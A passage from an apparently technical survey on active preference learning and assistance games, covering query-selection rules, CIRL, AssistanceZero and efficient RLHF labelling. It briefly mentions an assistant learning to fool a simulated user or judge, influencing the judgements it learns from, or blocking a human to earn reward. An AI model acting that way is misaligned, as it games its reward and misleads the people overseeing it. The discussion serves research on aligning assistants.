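Measuring progress in bits also wastes questions. Many different sets of weights lead to the same best path, so the robot can ask many questions to tell them apart without changing what it does. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

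They therefore have the robot look for two hypotheses that are both likely and that disagree badly about what to do, and show the person the best path under each. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write this score as

$$b(w_A)\,b(w_B)\,\big[R_A(\xi_A)-R_A(\xi_B)+R_B(\xi_B)-R_B(\xi_A)\big]$$

where b is the belief, ξ_A is the best path if the weights are w_A, and R_A is the reward under those weights. Each difference is the reward lost by acting on the wrong hypothesis, so the rule is called *maximum regret*. Wilde and colleagues use a ratio of costs instead of a difference, but the idea is the same.

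All the experiments used simulated users. In a driving task with four features, maximum regret and information gain did about equally well. Maximum regret did much better in a task where a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights. It found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while information gain still produced paths that were on average about 15% worse for the user than the best one after eight. Both rules estimated the weights poorly. Maximum regret also made the driving questions easier to answer. Users picked the path they really preferred 94% of the time, compared with 84% with information gain.

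Wilde and colleagues also tested which kind of error predicts poor performance in new situations. When they changed the traffic around the simulated car, the error in its path correlated at 0.92 with the path error in the original traffic. The error in the weights correlated at only 0.28 with how well the car did in the new traffic. This supports judging a learned reward function by the behaviour it produces, at least when the features describe the whole path. For the mobile robot, whose features described particular areas of the map, neither error predicted how well it did in new situations.

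A practical drawback of maximum regret is that the robot must be able to find the best path for any set of weights. The method also considers only two hypotheses at a time, so it may pick a pair that disagree dramatically when a less striking question would reduce the robot's uncertainty more.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what counts as getting the reward right. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two hypotheses agree, for example by whether they rank a set of paths in the same order. The robot then asks the question that should leave its remaining hypotheses in closest agreement:

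$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\sim b(\cdot\mid Q,q)}\,\big[f(w,w')\big]$$

This is useful when people answer questions in one setting and the agent works in another. For example, a robot can ask about simulated paths while f measures agreement on the paths a real robot would take. Similarly, an agent learning what makes a good scientific article can ask people to compare two paragraphs, which is easier than comparing two articles. In tests on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and text data, the method was up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that transferred to a new setting. That improvement depends on the designer having a realistic sample of the new setting.

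The file assistant example shows how these scores differ. Suppose, as before, that the owner is equally likely to want sorting or deleting, and prefers one to the other by 2. The owner is also equally likely to prefer long or short folder names, by 4, but neither plan renames anything.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain | Chance that two hypotheses drawn after the answer call for the same plan |
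|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same plan | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Sort or delete? | 0.50 | 0.47 bits | 0.79 |
| Long or short folder names? | 0.50 | 0.87 bits | 0.50 |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. Information gain is highest for the question about names, because the owner feels strongly about them and will answer reliably. The last column shows an example of the score Ellis and colleagues propose, which is highest for the only question that affects what happens to the files.

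### Watching before asking

A robot that starts with no information about what the person wants will ask many questions to learn the basics. *DemPref*, the method in the 2021 article by Bıyık and colleagues, has the person demonstrate the task first, for example by steering the robot's arm. The robot uses the demonstrations to form its initial belief about what the person wants, then refines it with preference queries.

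Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order gives at least as much information as asking first. For one demonstration D and one question, the argument is that

$$I(w;D)+I(w;q^*\mid D)\;\ge\;I(w;D)+I(w;\tilde q\mid D)$$

where q* is the answer to the question the robot would choose after seeing the demonstration, and q̃ is the answer to the one it would choose before. The robot doesn't choose the demonstration, so its contribution is the same in either order. The question can only improve if the robot knows more when choosing it.

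For a long series of questions, the inequality also requires the robot to choose the series well, which picking one question at a time doesn't guarantee. The proof assumes that people would give the same demonstration before and after the questions, though someone who has just compared 15 pairs of paths might demonstrate better. In simulations, demonstrating first was consistently but only slightly better.

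Having a demonstration at all made a bigger difference. A robot given one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a robot without one learned from 30 on a driving task, 35 on landing a spacecraft and 20 on moving an arm. But on the arm task, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one, because good demonstrations were hard to give and poor ones made it more confident in the wrong weights.

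In a study with 15 people and a physical robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues compared training the robot with five demonstrations to training it with one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants preferred the robot that had asked questions. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach its target, because it had put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. But participants didn't rate answering questions as easier than demonstrating, and some complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the robot to generate each question.

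DemPref also has a rule for when to stop. Each question has a cost c(Q), which might reflect the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when

$$\max_Q\,\big[I(w;q\mid Q)-c(Q)\big]<0$$

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the right time to stop if the aim is to maximise information minus human effort. That aim is questionable because the two have different units, so somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. In their tests, the researchers set this value using 100 simulated users.

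*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with demonstrations that are good in some respects and misleading in others. Someone steering a robot that is carrying a mug of coffee may concentrate on avoiding a laptop and forget to keep the mug away from a person. The robot may conclude that its distance from the person doesn't matter, and it will then waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

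Their method uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected, and a language model to guess which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then keeps what it learned about well-taught features, replaces what it learned about neglected ones with a flat belief, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights close to zero. Information gain then favours questions about the neglected features without any change to the scoring rule.

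In simulation, a robot arm carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. The edited belief led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had neglected both the utensil's distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

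The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on that when comparing paths. Merker and colleagues tested this on 12 people, who each tried the old and the edited belief, with and without an explanation. Editing the belief and adding an explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the participants' workload. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well explanations work when the robot picks the wrong ones.

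Explanations can also narrow the answers too much. If the person thinks only about their distance from the mug, the robot doesn't learn how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In simulations with a single neglected feature, robots that gave explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse. Some participants noticed the problem too. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature the robot had named, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should widen the person's focus as it becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when or how quickly to do so.

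### Asking about things that haven't happened

If a robot has to perform a path before asking a person about it, asking some of the most informative questions is dangerous. Merker and colleagues therefore showed their participants simulated paths. Having the robot perform only safe paths would create another problem, because a reward model trained without examples of bad behaviour tends to rate such behaviour too highly.

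Reddy and colleagues' method, *ReQueST*, generates hypothetical behaviour and asks people about it. They illustrate why this is useful with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train hit several people or divert it towards one. Someone who wants to save the most lives and someone who objects to actively causing harm will agree whenever one of the tracks is empty, which is nearly always. To find out which view a person holds, an agent must ask about a situation it may never have encountered.

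The agent first learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, using data that it collects without asking anyone anything. It then uses this model to generate imaginary sequences of events, and the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the agent treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It generates four kinds of sequence, each of which maximises a different score J:

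| What the agent imagines | Score J | Why it helps to have a person label it |
|---|---|---|
| Events it is unsure about | Average disagreement between the networks | The labels are likely to change its predictions |
| Events it expects to be very good | Total predicted reward | The person can catch mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit |
| Events it expects to be very bad | Total predicted reward, with the sign reversed | The agent gets examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data |
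| Events unlike any it has asked about | Average distance from earlier sequences | The agent covers more ground early on, when its uncertainty estimates are poor |

A sequence τ also has to be realistic enough for a person to judge, so the agent actually looks for

$$\max_\tau\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big]$$

where p(τ) is how likely the sequence is according to the agent's model of the world. If λ is too low, the person may not be able to make sense of what they see, and if it is too high, the agent never asks about anything unusual. In a car-racing game, the most realistic setting worked best. In a simple navigation task, the agent learned what it needed only when it could imagine being anywhere on the map.

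The navigation task involved a trap that the agent rarely came near during training but had to get around in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that could ask only about events in the training environment learned to recognise none of the unsafe states and failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the task so that asking about imagined positions would be essential. Their simulated users labelled every imagined position correctly, but a real person might find some of these questions baffling.

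ReQueST also doesn't remove all danger from learning. The agent in these experiments built its model of the world by acting at random, and may have visited unsafe states while doing so. Reddy and colleagues suggest building the model from safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead. They also point out that one model could serve many tasks, so the agent would take this risk only once.

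An agent can propose situations for a designer to test instead of asking about behaviour. Engineers usually write a reward function, find an unusual case where it fails, revise it and repeat, sometimes after the product is in use. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the agent speeds this up by looking for the unusual cases itself.

It treats the reward function the designer has written, w̃, as evidence about the one they really want, w*. The user model assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in the situations they have in mind:

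$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w,M})\big)$$

Here M is the test situation and ξ is what the robot would do there if it followed w̃. If a designer has tested a car only on open roads, for example, the agent learns little about how the designer wants the car to behave in heavy traffic. The agent proposes the situation that should give it the most information about w*, and the designer revises the reward function to work there as well.

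He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution, who designed reward functions for a simulated car changing lanes. The agent's proposals led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than random situations or situations crowded with other vehicles. Some of the most useful proposals looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward function made the car crash. In other cases the car narrowly missed another vehicle without doing anything the researchers counted as a violation, so a search for violations would not have found the problem.

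This works only if the agent can generate situations like those the car will meet. It also takes a lot of computation, because for each proposal the agent has to plan a path for every combination of candidate situation and sampled reward hypothesis.

### Choosing comparisons for training language models

Developers who train language models from human feedback face the same problem on a larger scale, but they usually ask raters to compare two responses to a prompt without trying to choose an informative pair. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether choosing informative pairs would help.

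For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses. The reward model consisted of ten small neural networks that scored each response, and their disagreement gave an estimate of uncertainty. The most successful method was *double Thompson sampling*. It picks one of the ten networks at random and takes the response that network scores highest. It repeats this until it gets a different response, then asks the rater to compare the two. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best.

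In the file example, the agent using Thompson sampling never asked a question. That problem doesn't arise here, because the agent must ask a question every time and only chooses which two responses to show.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to perform as well as ordinary sampling did after 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tried *infomax*, which picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the networks. It did very well at first but later fell far behind. They suggest that it kept learning about rewards even when this didn't help to identify the best responses. Information gain has the same weakness, which is why it favours the question about folder names.

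Uncertainty estimates also helped the agent recover from mistakes. In one example, the simulated rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. At times during training, double Thompson sampling favoured the less preferred response, but its estimate remained uncertain and eventually became correct. The best method without uncertainty estimates ended up favouring the less preferred response.

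Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, got similar savings with a larger model and a fuller version of the training process. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 pairs of small networks to estimate uncertainty. They chose the pair by a version of infomax:

$$\max_{Y,Y'}\;\operatorname{Var}_z\big[P_z(Y\text{ over }Y')\big]$$

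where P_z is the probability that network z gives to a rater preferring response Y to response Y′. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which say the same thing. The highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a rater's choice would be informative. Volume removal might well have favoured the first pair.

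With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the performance of standard training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its labels on responses from the original model, while the new one updated the language model after every batch of 64 comparisons. These updates improved performance considerably even when the pairs were chosen at random. They may also explain why infomax did so well this time, because the language model wrote fewer poor responses as it improved, and so infomax wasted fewer comparisons on them. Asghari and colleagues didn't test double Thompson sampling in this setting, and it might have done better still.

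Both teams simulated raters with larger Gemini models trained on human choices. These raters choose by the same formula the reward model assumes, and they never get tired or learn from earlier questions. In the 2024 experiments, when asked the same question twice, the simulated rater gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret this as disagreement within a pool of raters. Their method is therefore a faster way to learn what raters prefer on average.

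Researchers still disagree about which comparisons are most worth labelling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Its new methods favour pairs in which one response is predicted to be much better than the other. This seems to contradict the idea that a good question has an unpredictable answer, but these comparisons also serve as training examples, and a language model may learn more from a clear contrast than from two responses of similar quality.

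Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many methods choose questions using scores borrowed from the classical statistics of experiments, which don't suit preference data. They propose a method with a guarantee, based on the problem's difficulty, on how many labels it needs. In their tests, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones.

Training a model for several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, also takes more labels, because raters must judge each pair once for every objective. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) chooses the pair and the objective together, so a rater might judge only which of two responses is less harmful. *CoAct* (2026) saves human effort by letting the model label some pairs itself and combining these labels with human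 judgements on selected pairs. It also uses the examples that people have checked to guide the writing of new prompts.

As responses become more complex, people may need help to compare them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation. That could make each of the person's answers more informative, but it would also give the AI a chance to influence the judgement it is supposed to learn from.

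## Human and agent in one game: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Someone who knows that an agent is learning from them can make its job easier. The owner of the crowded desktop might file one invoice and one holiday photo by hand. Filing by hand is slow, but it shows the assistant where each kind of file belongs. The methods for choosing questions don't account for this kind of teaching, because their user models describe a person who never thinks about what the agent will conclude from an answer.

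In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled the person and the agent as two players on the same team. Their model, CIRL, is the best-known version of an assistance game. They saw two problems with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that learns that people want coffee in the morning, and adopts their reward function, will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward, whatever it turns out to be. The second problem is harder to fix. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do a task efficiently, as if no robot were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot cannot ask what a button does.

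### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the players the human, H, and the robot, R. For the file assistant, the parts of the game would be:

| Part | Symbol | On the desktop |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | Every possible arrangement of the files |
| The human's actions | A^H | Moving a file, typing an instruction, doing nothing |
| The robot's actions | A^R | Reading, moving or deleting files, asking a question |
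| Transition probabilities | T(s′ given s, a^H, a^R) | Where the files end up after both have acted |
| Reward parameters | Θ | Everything the owner might want, of which one, θ, is true |
| Reward function | R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | How good each step is for an owner who wants θ |
| Starting probabilities | P₀(s, θ) | How the files probably start out, and how likely each θ is |
| Discount factor | γ | How much less later rewards count |

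The game starts with a random draw of a state and a value of θ, and θ then stays fixed. Each value of θ is a reward hypothesis. Only the human sees which value was drawn, but both players know how likely each one was. At every step, both see the current state, act, and see what the other did. (Partially observable assistance games drop the assumption that both see the whole state.) Both players receive the same reward, but the robot can't use it to infer θ, because its policy may depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

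In 2014, Fern and colleagues published a similar model, the *hidden-goal* MDP, in which an assistant helps someone towards a goal it can't observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as a special case of CIRL in which θ is the goal. An important difference, they note, is that Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, so the assistant can predict what the human will do, but the human doesn't choose actions to teach the assistant. In CIRL, the human is a player and can give up some reward now to teach.

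Economists study a similar relationship in principal–agent models, where an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. The robot in CIRL has no desires of its own, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment entirely to what the robot doesn't know. This assumes that somebody built the robot that way, and the theorems don't cover a system that ended up with a different aim after training.

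### Where the teaching comes from

The reward function in a CIRL game has no term for teaching or learning, but both players have reason to do them. Suppose again that the assistant gives "sort" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" 0.4, and that the right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The owner is watching and can drag one old file into the bin, but the effort subtracts 1 from the reward.

An owner who wants sorting can do nothing and get 10, because the assistant will sort anyway. An owner who wants the old files deleted gets 0 by doing nothing, but can get 9 by dragging a file to the bin to show the assistant what they want. If the assistant knows that owners reason this way, it learns what they want from whether they drag a file, and the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Without the signal it would be 6.

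Researchers had also studied *optimal teaching*, in which the teacher aims to help the learner learn efficiently. In CIRL, the human teaches only when better decisions by the robot are worth more than the effort of teaching. They would not tell the robot that they are left-handed, for example, if knowing this would not improve its decisions. The off-switch game, a model of when an agent would let a person turn it off, builds on the same shared reward.

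### Two players, one planning problem

Planning for two players who each hold private information is usually much harder than planning for one. Each player has to consider what the other may have seen and how the other will interpret its actions. Exact methods for the general problem take doubly exponential time.

CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "if you want the old files deleted, drag one to the bin; otherwise do nothing". The human applies the rule to θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from the resulting action. This turns the game into a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ). There are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so 1,000 arrangements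 of files and two possible wishes give 2,000.

It follows that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. If two different conversations leave the files in the same arrangement and the probability of "sort" at 0.88, the assistant doesn't need to remember which one it had. The human's policy also depends on the robot's belief, so a human who plays perfectly has to keep track of that belief. They can do this because they have seen everything the robot has.

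### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-turn game to illustrate the value of teaching. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

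The robot will learn nothing more before it acts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act as if θ equaled its average under the robot's belief. If that average is m, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50, so the mixture is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

A human who is an "expert" in the usual sense ignores the robot, making two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. They would make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where every choice is worth 1. If a robot that expects an expert sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. After two staples it makes 90 staples, and after one of each it makes 50 of each.

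A human who knows how the robot will respond can add up the reward for both turns:

| The human makes | The robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is the best choice when 51 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which means

$$\frac{41}{92}<\theta<\frac{51}{92}$$

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human gives up 0.02 by making the mixture. In return, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

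When the human makes one of each, the robot learns that they have no strong preference, so it should avoid specialising. It also learns more from the human's other choices than it would from an expert's. If the human makes two paperclips, a robot that expects them to teach can infer that θ is at least 0.554, whereas from an expert it could infer only that θ is above 0.5. The robot's best actions stay the same, so the pair is in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

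The human doesn't teach the robot everything that would help it. At θ = 0.555, the mixture is better by 0.05 for the robot's turn, but the human would lose 0.11 by signalling this. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27, because the human departs from expert behaviour just 11% of the time. This gain is about 98% of what the pair would gain if the human could tell the robot θ.

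Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the person demonstrates expert behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption, because the best immediate action isn't always the best one for teaching the robot.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

They tested the same idea in a simulated grid with areas of higher and lower reward. The human steered a robot for the first half of the time. The program then moved the robot to a random position and let it act alone. The robot used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the reward from what it had seen.

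The expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. The instructive human chose a path τ by

$$\max_\tau\;\big[\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each feature of the map, and φ_θ is the average the robot would expect from someone with reward θ. The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalises paths that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets its weight. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the instructive human visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the true reward.

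The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, with either three or ten features. Instructive demonstrations led to significantly less regret and more accurate estimates in every comparison. The simulated humans knew exactly how the robot would interpret their movements, so the results show how much a perfectly informed teacher can help.

The robot's model of the human also affected how well the human could teach. The robot learned nothing if it assumed that people move at random. If it assumed that they always follow the best path, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human had no way to distinguish them. Regret was lowest when the robot expected people to choose good paths with some noise.

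### Learning and acting together

In reward learning, a system usually learns a reward function first, and then a planner optimises it. An assistance game combines these two stages. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) as showing that an assistant in such a game can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

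The difference is easiest to see when the person isn't available yet. Suppose the desktop's owner is out until the evening, and the assistant assigns "sort" a probability of 0.6. Sorting now has an expected reward of 6. The assistant could instead move the old files into a holding folder and leave the rest for later. A half-finished desktop is worth 3 to the owner, whatever they want. A planner that treats the learned reward function as final compares 6 with 3 and sorts.

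Now suppose the assistant expects to ask its owner in the evening. Finishing late reduces the reward by 1, the question reduces it by 0.5, and the owner's answer is reliable. Using the holding folder then leads to a reward of 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5, so the assistant uses it. This assistant has the same belief as the first one, but it also plans for what it will learn. In the paperclip game, the robot was right to act on its average estimate because it would never hear from the human again. An assistant that will hear from its user again should choose actions that let it use what the user tells it later.

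Combining the stages also improves the timing of questions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the desktop has no old files, in which case both plans are the same. A system that finishes learning before it starts work will ask "sort or delete?" anyway. An assistant that combines the stages can look at the files first and ask only if there are old ones, which avoids the question 30% of the time.

The agent can also learn before anyone answers a question. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, points out that the condition of a place where people have already been acting reflects what they want. If the owner has kept ten years of tax records in labelled folders, they probably don't want those records deleted, even if they forgot to say so. Shah's method is particularly good at finding things an agent should leave alone. On its own, it favours leaving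 everything as it is, because it assumes people have already arranged things to suit themselves. Shah therefore combines it with other evidence in an assistance setting, where the agent must maximise a reward function known only to the human.

The two-stage approach still has the advantage that developers can inspect the learned reward function before a planner uses it. An assistant that learns while it acts has to predict how a person will respond at every later step, so a wrong model of that person can also affect when it asks questions and what it does while it waits for answers.

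### Making the games easier to solve

The coordinator makes CIRL simpler in principle, but it still has to choose among many possible rules for the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. At each step, each player can prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They get a reward of 1 if they make the meal the human wants.

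Each player has four possible actions. A rule assigns the human one action for each recipe, so with two recipes there are 4² = 16 rules. The coordinator pairs a rule with one of the robot's four actions, so at every step there are 64 combinations with two recipes and 16,384 with six.

Malik and colleagues noticed that a planner doesn't have to try every rule. When it evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot will respond to each thing the human might do. The human knows θ, so the planner can work out the human's best action directly. The value of a robot plan σ becomes

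$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

where s includes θ, a^R is the robot's next action, and v(a^H) is the plan it will follow if the human does a^H. The planner now has to compare only the robot's four actions at each step, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the best solution.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The old method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one took less than half a second with up to six. The new method also works when the human makes mistakes. The planner then averages over the actions the human might take, treating better actions as more likely, instead of assuming the human always takes the best one.

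In the game's solutions, the human signals the recipe in ways that nobody programmed. In the game with two recipes, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, which only the soup needs, while a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot infers that the human doesn't want soup, since they would have picked tomatoes, and makes the sandwich. Malik and colleagues compared this with a human who ignores the robot's need to learn and picks at random among the ingredients that suit the recipe. The human and robot always made the right meal when the human signaled, but failed up to half the time when the human picked at random.

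In another test, with four recipes, the robot's user model was sometimes wrong about how the human behaved. Pairs in which the human taught succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, even when the human made noisy choices. When the human didn't teach, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time with perfect choices and 40% with noisy ones. Most of the benefit in this game came from the human's behavior rather than the robot's user model. Averaged over all the humans, a robot that expected a rational human who didn't teach did about as well as one that expected a teacher.

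### A building game with 10^400 goals

A real assistant could face far more goals than any program can list, whereas a cooking game has only a handful of recipes. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human and the assistant work in the same space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the plan of the house. There are about 10^400 possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions. Each correct step towards the house earns 1 point, and each incorrect step loses 1.

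The researchers first fixed a model of how people build, which reduced the game to a POMDP for the assistant. They then trained the assistant with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the goal usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so the clearest lesson early in training is to stop placing them. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon, in which an unsure controller hardly acts.

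AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network outputs a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action. A tree search uses these outputs to simulate what might happen and choose an action.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated human on houses that the assistants had not seen in training:

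| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the test.

To improve PPO, the researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so it could place the blocks itself. With a shared reward, it gains nothing by taking over work the human would have done equally well.

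The choice of user model mattered too. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real players poorly. Models that imitated recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning because it predicted actions well and built at about the same speed as people. The recordings it learned from came from only five people, who played 18 games between them.

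Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like current products. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next without seeing the plan, as code-completion tools do. Another started from that model and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. Each saved the simulated human about five actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. They didn't test full training from human feedback. In that method, people usually compare single responses, and it is hard to say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

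Real people also built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove the others. Each correction helped build the house and also gave the assistant information about the plan.

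Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because the reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would also gain less by fooling the simulated user, since the judge would see the task description, though it could still learn to fool the judge.

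### What an algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero does well in tests but has no proven guarantees. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for a simpler game that the players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees their current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in CIRL, this assistant sees its reward after every round. For a file assistant, this would mean the owner rates every clean-up honestly.

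The measure is *assistance regret*, the difference between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues multiply the second quantity by a factor α:

$$R_T^{\alpha}=\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(\pi_H^t,\pi_A^t;\theta_t)$$

Here π_H and π_A are the human's and the assistant's policies, and T is the number of rounds. The algorithms work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Regret grows more slowly than T, so over time the pair's average reward reaches at least 63% of the best possible or gets arbitrarily close to that level.

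The computation is difficult because even ten possible preferences and five actions for each player give 5^15, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify it by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. For example, the owner might have five buttons, each with a fixed response from the assistant, and press whichever gives the best result for what they want that day. A useful new response adds less to a menu that already has many good ones. This property, called *submodularity*, lets known algorithms find, in reasonable time, a menu worth at least 63% of the best one.

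Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best result in their game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses the *maximum coverage* problem. Suppose each response satisfies some of the owner's possible wishes, and the assistant has to choose five responses that satisfy as many as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best result in this kind of problem is NP-hard. The limit applies to the hardest large games. With only a few buttons and responses, a computer can find the best menu by trying them all.

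The players also have to coordinate without sharing a plan. In the proposed solution, the human's algorithm rarely changes its policy, and the assistant adapts after each change. Regret then grows like T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of human actions stand for assistant policies, regret grows like T^(1/2). Ignoring other factors, this reduces regret after a million rounds from about 32,000 to 1,000.

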